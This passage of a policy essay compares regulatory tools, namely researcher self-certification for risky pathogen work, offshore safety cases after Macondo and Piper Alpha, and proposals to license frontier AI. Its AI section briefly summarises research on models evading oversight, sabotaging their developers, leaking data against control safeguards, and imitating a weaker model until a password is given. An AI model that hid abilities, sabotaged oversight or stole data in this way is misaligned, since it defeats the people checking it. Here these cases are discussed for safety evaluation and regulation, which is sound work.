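Under P3CO, the funding agency decided which projects to refer for review. Its staff had no personal stake in a particular experiment, though they had already decided they wanted to fund it. The July 2026 policy puts the first decision on the researcher, who must state in writing whether the project might qualify. Answering yes leads to a full risk assessment and a review that may take 90 days, so a scientist with a borderline project has a reason to answer no.

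To counter this, an official at the university must certify the application, and the funding agency checks the answer. The new review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative answers each year. A researcher or institution that makes a false statement can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The same penalty can apply for failing to recognize and report dangerous results, which makes it riskier not to look for them.

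In the invented example, auditing a quarter of the 100 unflagged proposals would uncover about 25. If the auditors stopped 80% of those, the total stopped would rise from 80 to 100, or half of the dangerous proposals. The threat of an audit might help more, by making researchers more candid. But the policy allows these audits without setting a minimum. Auditors also have to find a danger in a file where the researchers reported none.

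### Results that nobody can take back

Laboratory containment doesn't stop the spread of information, such as the list of mutations that made the virus dangerous. In December 2011 the NSABB asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the ferret papers. Officials couldn't find a workable way to share the full versions with only the scientists who needed them. After the researchers revised their papers, the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export license before sending the revised paper to *Science*, because it considered the knowledge itself a sensitive export. It granted the license, and both papers appeared in 2012.

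By then the US government had already paid for the experiments, and the researchers knew the answer. If a result would be too dangerous to publish, the best time to object is before anyone starts. Under the July 2026 policy, reviewers therefore count hazardous information as a possible harm when they assess a proposal, and a project's safety plan can require researchers to warn a journal before submitting a paper. But the policy only suggests that journals consider special review procedures. It also doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even research meant to design new pathogens, unless the work involves a foreign country or organization on the government's list of concerns. The full review comes when someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory, and by then the design may be public.

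### Do vague rules stop useful work?

Many scientists think the July 2026 definition is far too broad. ASM, the main US society of microbiologists, said the policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the government intends to discourage infectious disease research in general. Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, says the policy could be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive". Both spoke to *Science*, as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

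The suspensions of 2025 give this objection some weight. They stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it. Studying how the bacterium resists drugs can involve creating resistant strains, and drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes.

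The government's reply is in the policy itself, which covers only experiments that also threaten serious harm to society. Reviewers should weigh that risk against an experiment's value for new treatments. The policy doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and an experiment doesn't count as potentially dangerous if experts consider a dangerous outcome "technically possible, but highly unlikely." Supporters of restrictions also doubt that the riskiest work has much practical value. When GAO asked eight experts, chosen to represent a range of views, whether such work had helped produce vaccines or treatments, four said yes and four said no.

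As written, the requirement of serious harm should exempt most tuberculosis research. But without guidance from NIH, neither the scientist planning a project nor the university that has to certify the application can tell how officials will interpret "serious". The review body must report publicly on its recommendations each year. If those reports include the reasons for individual decisions, they could be a better guide than the definition, and they would provide some of the information that GAO has since 2023 been asking HHS to publish.

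## Offshore oil: permits on paper and the safety case

BP had the US government's permission to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, where a blowout on April 20, 2010 killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history. In Britain, after 167 people died in the 1988 fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha platform, the government made every offshore operator argue in writing that its installation was acceptably safe. Such an argument, backed by evidence about a particular system in a particular use, is called a safety case. AI researchers have borrowed the idea because a developer, like an oil company, usually knows far more about its system than any official does.

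### What the government approved at Macondo

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from the leases. It also reviewed environmental effects, issued drilling permits and inspected the rigs.

Federal law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. MMS carried out four reviews that covered Macondo, according to Alexander's *The 2010 Oil Spill* (2011), a report for Congress. Two were full impact statements on leasing across large areas, and the third was a shorter assessment of one lease sale. For the fourth, on BP's drilling plan in April 2009, the agency used a categorical exclusion, which exempts a routine activity from further study.

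In the broadest of these reviews, MMS used past spills to estimate that a large platform spill would release 1,500 barrels, and it did not consider the effects of a bigger one. Macondo released about 4.1 million barrels into the Gulf, roughly 2,700 times as much. Yet MMS seems to have followed its own procedure for that part of the Gulf, and the law gave it only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

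Companies also had to file plans for responding to a spill. After the blowout, a House committee obtained the plans of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. One contractor had written all five, and much of the text was identical, according to the *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010). Four of the plans discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. If a well got out of control, BP promised to "assemble a team of technical experts", and three of the other companies used the same words. BP also claimed in its plan that it could handle 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the well's peak flow. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, reported that MMS approved every plan.

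All five companies relied on the same cleanup contractor and the same store of chemicals in Mississippi. Sharing equipment is reasonable, since two companies are unlikely to have blowouts at once. But regulators evidently approved the plans without requiring anyone to show that the equipment could do what the companies claimed.

### The test that no rule described

When a crew finishes drilling, it pumps cement to the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. The Macondo crew checked the cement with a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. Something did leak in, but BP's supervisors on the rig misread the result, accepting an explanation from experienced crew members that the National Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) calls "facially implausible". The crew then went on replacing the heavy drilling mud, which had been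 holding back the oil and gas, with seawater.

No regulation specified how to run this test or what result counted as a pass, according to the *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011). Graham and Reilly chaired the commission President Obama appointed to investigate. BP hadn't trained its supervisors in the test, and it kept changing its procedure for closing the well until the last minute. An inspector could have checked the rig against every MMS rule without learning whether its crew could recognize a failed test.

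The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the companies could have prevented the blowout, and traced most of their mistakes to bad management. It also faulted the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). According to the commission's recommendations, MMS had tried for years to introduce a management-based rule that would have required companies to have a documented system for managing safety, including their contractors' work. The industry objected, and the agency did not adopt the rule until September 2010.

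Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission as saying that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". Political demand for lease revenue and industry demand for quick permits both made safety a lower priority. But the agency's revenue role may explain less than it seems to. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan has challenged the common view of agencies that combine regulation with other duties. MMS already kept revenue collection in a separate division, and Congress and several presidents had wanted more drilling, so an agency without that role might have faced much the same pressure. The commission's investigators also found no evidence that ethical lapses at MMS had helped cause the blowout, according to a passage reproduced on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy.

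The Interior Department split MMS into three bodies, much as Congress had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The commission recommended going further, with an independent safety agency and, for very deep water and other frontier areas, a safety case like those Britain required.

### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform took a pump out of service and removed its safety valve. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded. The platform's walls could resist fire but not a blast, and neighboring platforms kept producing, which fed the fire through the connecting pipelines. Many of the dead had gathered in the living quarters to wait for helicopters that could not land.

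The Department of Energy had regularly inspected Piper Alpha, found defects and successfully prosecuted its operator, Occidental. But according to a minister's summary of the public inquiry in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the department's inspections put too little emphasis on how Occidental managed safety. An inspector can find a corroded ladder by checking equipment, but has to examine how the operator manages work to discover that one shift doesn't reliably tell the next which pumps are safe to start.

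Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to work out the dangers of their own installations and defend their conclusions to a regulator. He also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The operators' trade association had suggested a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations.

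Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation in British waters unless HSE has accepted its safety case. Acceptance is therefore a license, although the operator remains responsible for safety.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, and for a British oil platform the main claim is that the operator has reduced the risks of a major accident to "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British law, this means the operator must make any improvement unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

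The argument in a safety case breaks the main claim into smaller, checkable ones, and each needs evidence, such as a calculation, a test or a maintenance record. The regulator challenges the weak points, and the operator responds with better evidence or changes the installation. After the regulator accepts the case, the operator must revise it when the installation or the evidence changes.

In an invented example, an operator claims that it has done everything reasonably practicable about gas fires in one part of a platform. It argues that a serious fire would happen only if leaking gas ignited and an emergency valve failed to cut off the supply. Its evidence is that gas ignites there once in 50 years and that the valve fails one time in 50. Such a fire would kill 20 people, so the expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.008 a year, or 0.2 over the platform's remaining 25 years.

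A second valve would cost £3 million and prevent nine-tenths of those deaths, which comes to about £17 million for each death prevented. If both sides agree that anything above £10 million per death is grossly disproportionate, the operator can justify leaving the valve out.

The regulator asks where the valve's failure rate came from. The rate is the manufacturer's figure for new valves, but the platform's own records show three failures in 30 tests.

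| | Manufacturer's figure | Platform's records |
|---|---|---|
| Valve fails when needed | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected deaths over 25 years | 0.2 | 1 |
| Deaths prevented by a second valve | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Cost per death prevented | £16.7 million | £3.3 million |

The operator now has to install the second valve. The original safety case was logically sound, and a reviewer who checked only its completeness and arithmetic would have accepted it. The operator should also state in the revised case how often the crew will test both valves and what failure rate would reopen the question.

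### Did it make platforms safer?

HSE examined the early results in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). By the end of March 1995 it had finished assessing 92 cases for existing installations and had accepted 89. The other three were held up for administrative reasons or didn't legally need acceptance. HSE scrutinised the cases despite the high acceptance rate, sending operators 588 written objections serious enough to block acceptance or possibly block it. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines, and others improved their emergency power supplies or the fire protection on their escape routes. The owner of one drilling rig failed to show that its risks were tolerable, withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

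These are clear examples of substantive control, but their effect on accidents is harder to establish. HSE compared predicted deaths before and after the planned improvements at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures. The predicted total fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

That is a prediction by the operators and their contractors, who had an interest in showing that their improvements would work. The starting figure also looks too high. The 13 installations employed about 8% of the offshore workforce, so 4 deaths a year among them would correspond to 50 across the industry, when the actual number in the mid-1990s was in single figures. HSE had not tested whether the sample was representative, so it may have been more dangerous than average. HSE also acknowledged that commercial redevelopment and other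 rules caused some of the reduction.

Companies had started making changes before the law required a safety case. By the end of 1990 they expected to have spent £750 million on safety since Piper Alpha. Only 9 of the 21 companies surveyed for HSE said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others credited Cullen's report. Companies probably did some of the earlier work because they expected the regulations, so the survey could understate the regulations' effect.

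Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is limited evidence that the safety case works. If such disasters used to happen at random, on average once every 20 years, there would be about a one in five chance of none in the 31 years since 1995. Comparisons between countries don't settle the matter either. The National Commission found that the United States had the highest reported rate of offshore deaths among its peers, which included Britain and Norway, but also the lowest reported rate of injuries, so its records were probably incomplete. And Norway does not require a safety case in the British form.

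Australia did have safety cases in August 2009, when its Montara well blew out and leaked for ten weeks. As at Macondo, the crew had already cemented the well. The national safety regulator assessed the rig's safety case, but a regional government department was responsible for approving the well's design, so the safety case could not guard against hazards in that design.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for the whole method as poor, although they work on safety cases themselves. Most of it is interviews and accounts of individual projects. They think safety cases should be compared with other ways of spending the same money, such as following detailed technical standards. Operators had spent roughly £1.2–1.4 billion on complying with the British regulations by the end of 1995, and nobody knows how much safety the same sum would have bought under better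 inspections. The HSE evaluation gives good reason to think the regime led to worthwhile repairs, but it does not show that a safety case was the best way to get them.

### Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The danger came from the original design and later modifications, and had been present for years.

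BAE Systems, which maintained the Nimrod's design, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He called the actual document "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

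The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case believed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. By the 3/*n* rule used for drug trials, even 30 years without a certain kind of accident can't rule out a rate of one such accident every ten years. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed over its work. QinetiQ supported the result without properly checking it.

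In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other faults in military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the equipment. He had recommended calling them "Risk Cases". That name discourages authors from starting with the conclusion that the equipment is safe, though it would not have fixed the Nimrod by itself. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that he also wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand and written in-house.

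### When the argument disciplines the operator

Cullen said that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. They can serve that purpose only if the people who understand the system do the thinking, early enough to act on what they find. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), a guide to the method, warns that cases written after the fact are prone to confirmation bias. By then the design is expensive to change, and the people writing the case are under pressure to show that it is safe.

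A safety case can be useful even when it is written after the equipment is in use. Most of the first British cases covered installations that were already operating, and they still led to repairs. But 167 people had recently died on a British platform, and the companies faced a regulator that could read the calculations, demand better ones and stop an installation from operating. The Nimrod's safety case, by contrast, went to a Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet, had helped write the document and needed the aircraft to keep flying.

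A reviewer therefore needs independence, expertise and access to the evidence behind the document. In the valve example, the manufacturer's figure looked credible until someone asked for the platform's records. The reviewer must also be able to refuse without causing a crisis its superiors will not tolerate.

Without these conditions, an operator can most easily satisfy the reviewer by hiring a consultant who knows what accepted documents look like. The Gulf spill plans show the result, although they were not safety cases. A safety case can fail in the same way if reviewers reward familiar wording, or if the people running the system never read it. Even in the generally favorable British evaluation, more than one in five offshore workers thought that HSE wrote the safety cases.

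### Safety cases for AI

AI researchers have mostly been working out what a convincing argument would look like. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, takes the simplest approach, which is to argue that a model is incapable of the harm. It tests whether models can evade oversight and reason about their own situation, and argues that a model that fails is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer. The models tested showed no worrying level of either ability. The argument no longer applies once a model passes the tests.

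A developer then has to argue that its precautions would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for a hypothetical AI agent used inside a company, claiming that the agent will not leak sensitive information. For evidence, a red team builds models to steal data and runs them against the company's safeguards in an imitation of the real workplace. The argument depends on the red team bringing out the model's full ability to steal data, on the safeguards working at least as well in real use as in the test, and on the developer extrapolating cautiously from the results. A regulator could challenge any of these points, much as HSE might challenge the claimed failure rate of a valve.

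*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers dangerous users instead of a dangerous model. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards, and the developer uses the result to estimate how many of these users would give up. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release, so it can respond quickly when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. These updates are the revision step of a safety case, done at closer to the pace at which AI systems change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes expiry dates for audit findings for a similar purpose.

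The AI company Anthropic has written arguments of this kind about real models. In October 2025 it published a risk report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or its oversight, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic published a similar risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Customers were already using each model when its report came out, so if a reviewer had found a fatal flaw in the argument, Anthropic would have had to decide whether to withdraw the model.

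## The 2023 proposals for an AI licensing agency, and the objections

Licensing became a serious proposal in Washington in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On April 19 Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, told a Senate committee that "we need a licensing regime", according to *Certified Safe*. On May 16 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked another Senate committee for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Tom Wheeler, a former telecommunications regulator who thinks licensing is the wrong tool, quotes the request in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Companies seldom ask Congress to license them, and Altman's request attracted a good deal of suspicion.

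In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law that would require companies to register the development of sophisticated general-purpose models and get a license from an independent oversight body to deploy them. According to Guha and colleagues, a company would qualify by maintaining programs for managing risk, governing data, testing models before deployment and reporting harmful incidents. The body could also audit the company. The licensing requirements are mostly management duties, so an applicant could meet them without reaching any particular test result.

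Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licensing dominant online platforms, which they defined by numbers of users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before ChatGPT, so a company can release a transformative model without already being dominant.

### Licensing release or licensing training

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the case for licensing in more detail. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They compared a license to release a model widely with drug approval, but thought it might not be enough by itself, because someone could steal or leak the model before release, or the company could use it internally. Companies also give unreleased models to paid testers, so there is no clear point at which an experiment becomes a product. A company might also prefer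 to keep its best model to itself and sell the inventions that come from it.

They therefore suggested that governments might license development too. A developer would have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. The United States already regulates some research this way. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and laboratories must register to hold select agents.

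Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 might impose excessive burdens, and that governments should first invest in standards and tests. They also cited a survey of 51 experts, in which 98% at least somewhat agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before deployment, and 94% that they should do so before training. Support for these assessments does not imply support for giving a government the power to stop the companies.

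Other proposals divided licensing into more steps. Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes an arrangement in which Microsoft would need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to deploy it. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a British proposal, would license training above 10²⁵ FLOP, data centers capable of more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and applications built on licensed models. Applications that added no significant capability would be approved automatically.

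A data center at ControlAI's limit would need about three years at full speed to reach the training threshold. The limit therefore covers many facilities that could not train a model that large alone in a practical amount of time, though a developer might combine several. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting limit for computing clusters a thousand times higher, at 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

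### A model's path through "Certified Safe"

*Certified Safe* describes a Federal AI Administration that would certify models roughly as the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer planning to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP would report this to the agency, which could also call in smaller projects with unusual designs for review. When the proposal appeared in August 2024, no model had passed the threshold.

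The developer would next apply for permission to train. Its application would describe the model, the training data, the schedule, the safety precautions and the security of the data center. The developer would also predict the model's test scores at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. A board of officials and independent experts would check the predictions and use them to decide which precautions were necessary. The developer would have a reason to be accurate, because overestimating the scores would mean paying for unnecessary security and underestimating them could lead to an interruption later.

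Training a frontier model takes months, and during that time the agency would have the developer test saved copies of the unfinished model and revise its predictions if the results fell outside the agreed range. The board could pause the run, for example if the model was already among the best in the world a third of the way through and still improving.

Meanwhile the agency and the developer would draw up the certification basis, a list of requirements for the finished model. The developer would then plan experiments to show that the model met each one. Aircraft requirements can be very specific, such as the rule that emergency lights must provide the required illumination for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also writes special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380.

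After training, the developer would run the experiments. Officials would observe some of them and repeat a sample, preferably without telling the developer which ones. They would have full access to the model and could run private tests. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could change the model and repeat much of the testing, or ask to deploy it in a more limited setting where that requirement didn't apply.

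The final certificate would state how the developer could deploy the model, and any other deployment would be illegal. The certificate would not expire, but the agency would keep inspecting the company, collecting incident reports and testing the model with new techniques.

This procedure is thorough, but it lacks a list of requirements for models to meet. *Certified Safe* describes what good requirements should look like and gives a few examples, such as a low enough rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias. It rates both writing the list and proving that a model meets it as "deep" challenges, meaning that approval regulation can't succeed without significant further work on them. Until someone does that work, the agency could still insist on better security and learn a great deal about models before their release, but it would have no clear standard for refusing to approve one.

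Cheating is another serious problem. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road, and the deception ended in 2015 after an employee defied supervisors and told regulators. An AI developer could similarly show the agency one model and deploy another. Researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. *Certified Safe* suggests checking training records and hardware, and protecting whistleblowers.

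### From giving notice to waiting for approval

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted online in July 2025) describes how, instead of starting with a new agency, a duty to notify could gradually become a license. Companies would first tell the government about planned frontier training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case. Eventually they could need regulators' approval before starting a run, as with some dangerous biology experiments and rocket launches. A separate duty to share test results could likewise become a license to deploy.

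Belfield would enforce this by restricting the supply of advanced chips so that only compliant companies could accumulate large numbers of them. Auditors could look for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run.

Belfield thinks the extra burden would be small, because companies already plan carefully and assess risks before spending so much on training. That is plausible for the paperwork, but waiting for a decision could cost companies far more, especially if competitors abroad didn't have to wait, and a refusal could waste their investment in chips and electricity. A government that starts by requiring only notification can at least learn how long its reviews take before it makes companies wait for them.

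### Can a license stop dangerous models from spreading?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that licensing would fail against malicious developers, the people it most needed to stop, because they won't apply for a license. The government would have to find them, and its best clue would be their use of large amounts of computation. But the computation needed for any given capability keeps falling, and eventually too many people will be able to afford it for anyone to watch them all. The government would then need increasingly intrusive surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. They concluded that licensing would at most "buy a few years of time".

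Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable models anyone could download. Its developers used 384 processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At $1.44 an hour, the lowest cloud price Narayanan and Kapoor cite, that comes to about $800,000.

Supporters of licensing can accept almost all of this. Frontier training still takes huge data centers, and *Certified Safe* considers secret training at that scale one of the easier problems, because few facilities can do it and the spending is hard to hide. A few years could also be valuable if people used them to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software or improving defenses against disease. Supporters and critics disagree largely about whether anyone would use the time that way.

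Freely downloadable models are harder to regulate because their users don't need to train anything. Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compares them to pirate radio. The FCC once shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Inspectors can locate a radio station by its broadcasts, but someone can run a downloaded model in private. Requiring a license to release a model could stop a company from publishing the weights of its next one, but it would not affect models already in circulation.

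### How a compute threshold wears out

Regulators can apply a compute threshold before there is a model to test, but the threshold tracks danger only as long as the same amount of computation produces about the same capability.

Suppose that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* every year. The time until it has fallen tenfold is then:

years = log(10) / log(*r*)

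If *r* is 3, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵ about 2.1 years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation that triggers the rule.

*Certified Safe* reports figures that imply a faster decline. The computation used in training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, and algorithms had improved at a similar speed. If *r* is 4, the tenfold fall takes 1.7 years, and a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2024 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor give an older, lower figure. The computation needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 a year.

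| Yearly fall in computation needed | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 4.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

Any of these rates could change. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that thresholds could become even less reliable if AI systems take over much of AI research and discover more efficient methods.

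A regulator updating the threshold has to decide what it is for, because a single number can't both control a particular ability and single out the newest models for long. At the fourfold rates, after two years the largest training runs use 16 times as much computation as before, while matching an old model takes a sixteenth as much, which makes the gap between them 256-fold. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, has to keep lowering the threshold and licensing more developers. If it is worried about surprises from the newest models, it should raise the threshold so that only those models need a license, as Belfield intends.

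Even if costs stopped falling, a threshold based on training compute would be an imperfect test of what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason about a question before answering. It generally does better with more time to reason, so some of its ability comes from computation during use, which the threshold doesn't count. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects.

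Training is also becoming harder to define. Developers use existing models to generate training data, and it is unclear whether that computation should count. They also restart failed runs from a saved copy and may have to decide whether to count the lost work. A legislature could settle these questions, but companies near the threshold would have an incentive to exploit its answers.

### Who benefits from a license?

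Altman's support made many critics wonder what OpenAI had to gain. Lawyers, security staff and months of waiting cost a small company almost as much as a large one, so requiring a license may protect large companies from competition. Those companies can then use their profits and their standing as approved experts to influence the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a safety risk if thousands of applications depend on the same few models, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit all the applications built on it.

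Wheeler saw something similar at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of these obligations. In Wheeler's view, the licenses ended up protecting the businesses that held them.

The comparison with broadcast licensing exaggerates how much an AI license would have to exclude companies. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so a broadcast license has to exclude somebody, but an AI agency could license every developer that met its standard. Companies might still get the conditions of an AI license weakened over time, and they would have plenty of money to spend on trying.

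The usual way to protect small companies is to set a high threshold. *Certified Safe* calls the problem "shallow", because a company that can spend more than $100 million on training can probably pay for compliance. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidies for smaller organizations. A threshold protects small companies only while it is expensive to reach. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers companies with far less money, and a regulator that lowers it to keep up with a dangerous capability adds to their burden. Licenses that try harder to prevent diffusion are therefore more likely to entrench large companies.

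Wheeler wanted Congress to keep the new agency and the safety standards but drop the license. As a model, Wheeler offered the FCC's standards for electronic devices, which limit radio interference without dictating design and applied even to the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. But if a manufacturer must get a device certified before selling it, the certification is also a license. Wheeler's real objection is to giving a few companies privileged status, which a standard that applies to everyone largely avoids.

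### What would the agency test?

Guha and colleagues doubt that an agency could write such a standard for a general-purpose model. Crash tests work because engineers know roughly how cars crash, but a developer may not know most of a model's future uses when applying for a license. Updates are also a problem, as in the comparison with drugs. Requiring a new license for every update would overwhelm the agency and lead developers to delay useful repairs. If no update needed one, the model in use would soon differ from the one the agency had licensed.

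The FDA has been trying to solve the problem of updates to medical devices. Under a "predetermined change control plan", a manufacturer describes certain future changes in its original application and can make them without applying again. Such a plan suits a program that reads X-rays, because the manufacturer can say in advance which results should improve and how to check. A plan would be harder to write for a chatbot that writes software and gives medical advice, although a developer could still get advance permission for narrow changes such as blocking a newly discovered misuse.

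Milder rules than licensing would still require expertise. Guha and colleagues also examine disclosure, registration and audits, and find that each depends on abilities that the government or the developers may lack.

| Rule | What has to be possible |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers can collect the information, and officials can tell whether it is relevant and true |
| Registration | The criteria for registering follow the risk, and officials can find those who evade them |
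| Licensing | Officials can set a standard without knowing every use, judge updates and revoke licenses |
| Audit | Auditors have consistent criteria and are independent of the company |

Smith agrees that most of the expertise is in companies and universities, and suggests that the agency use contractors while it builds up a technical staff. An agency can't run a sensible licensing system without a good test, but companies have less reason to develop good tests if no agency demands them. In drug regulation, agencies and clinical trials developed together over decades. Anderljung and colleagues would start with standards and evaluation methods, which avoids licensing based on bad tests but leaves companies free to release models in the meantime.

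Guha and colleagues also ask whether the model is the right thing to control. In 2023 a widely reported exercise at MIT suggested that chatbots could help students with no scientific training learn how to cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, and suggested that regulating laboratories and the suppliers of materials might work better. Their comparison used an early version of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Their suggestion is still good for biological weapons, which someone has to physically make, but it would not help against a cyberattack or a model that deceives its own developer.

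### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose avoiding many of these definitions by regulating companies. In their sample wording, the law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to do so in the current one. Legislators could choose another figure. Financial regulators already set different rules for banks of different sizes, partly because financial products change quickly and a safe product can become dangerous if the bank is badly run.

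A company-wide rule covers dangers that a license for a single model can miss. A spy might steal the design of a powerful training method from the company, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems unnoticed. Several small models working together might do something that none of them could do alone. Under a company-wide rule, the developer could report regularly on major new capabilities in any of its systems, and separately before any decision that might greatly increase the danger. The law wouldn't need to define when an updated model becomes a new one.

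It also gives companies less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities than a law that applied only to models with those abilities would, because coverage depends on the company's budget. A company may still prefer not to find something it would have to report.

A company could try to escape the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such a trick would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

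Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with dangerous models from companies that spend less. Suppose one company spends $1.2 billion a year and releases a small model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, while another spends $200 million and trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The spending rule would cover only the first company, while a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP or more would cover only the second company's model. If many cheap models became able to help with biological weapons, Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those models. They still think society would need to supervise the leading companies, whose systems would pose dangers of their own.

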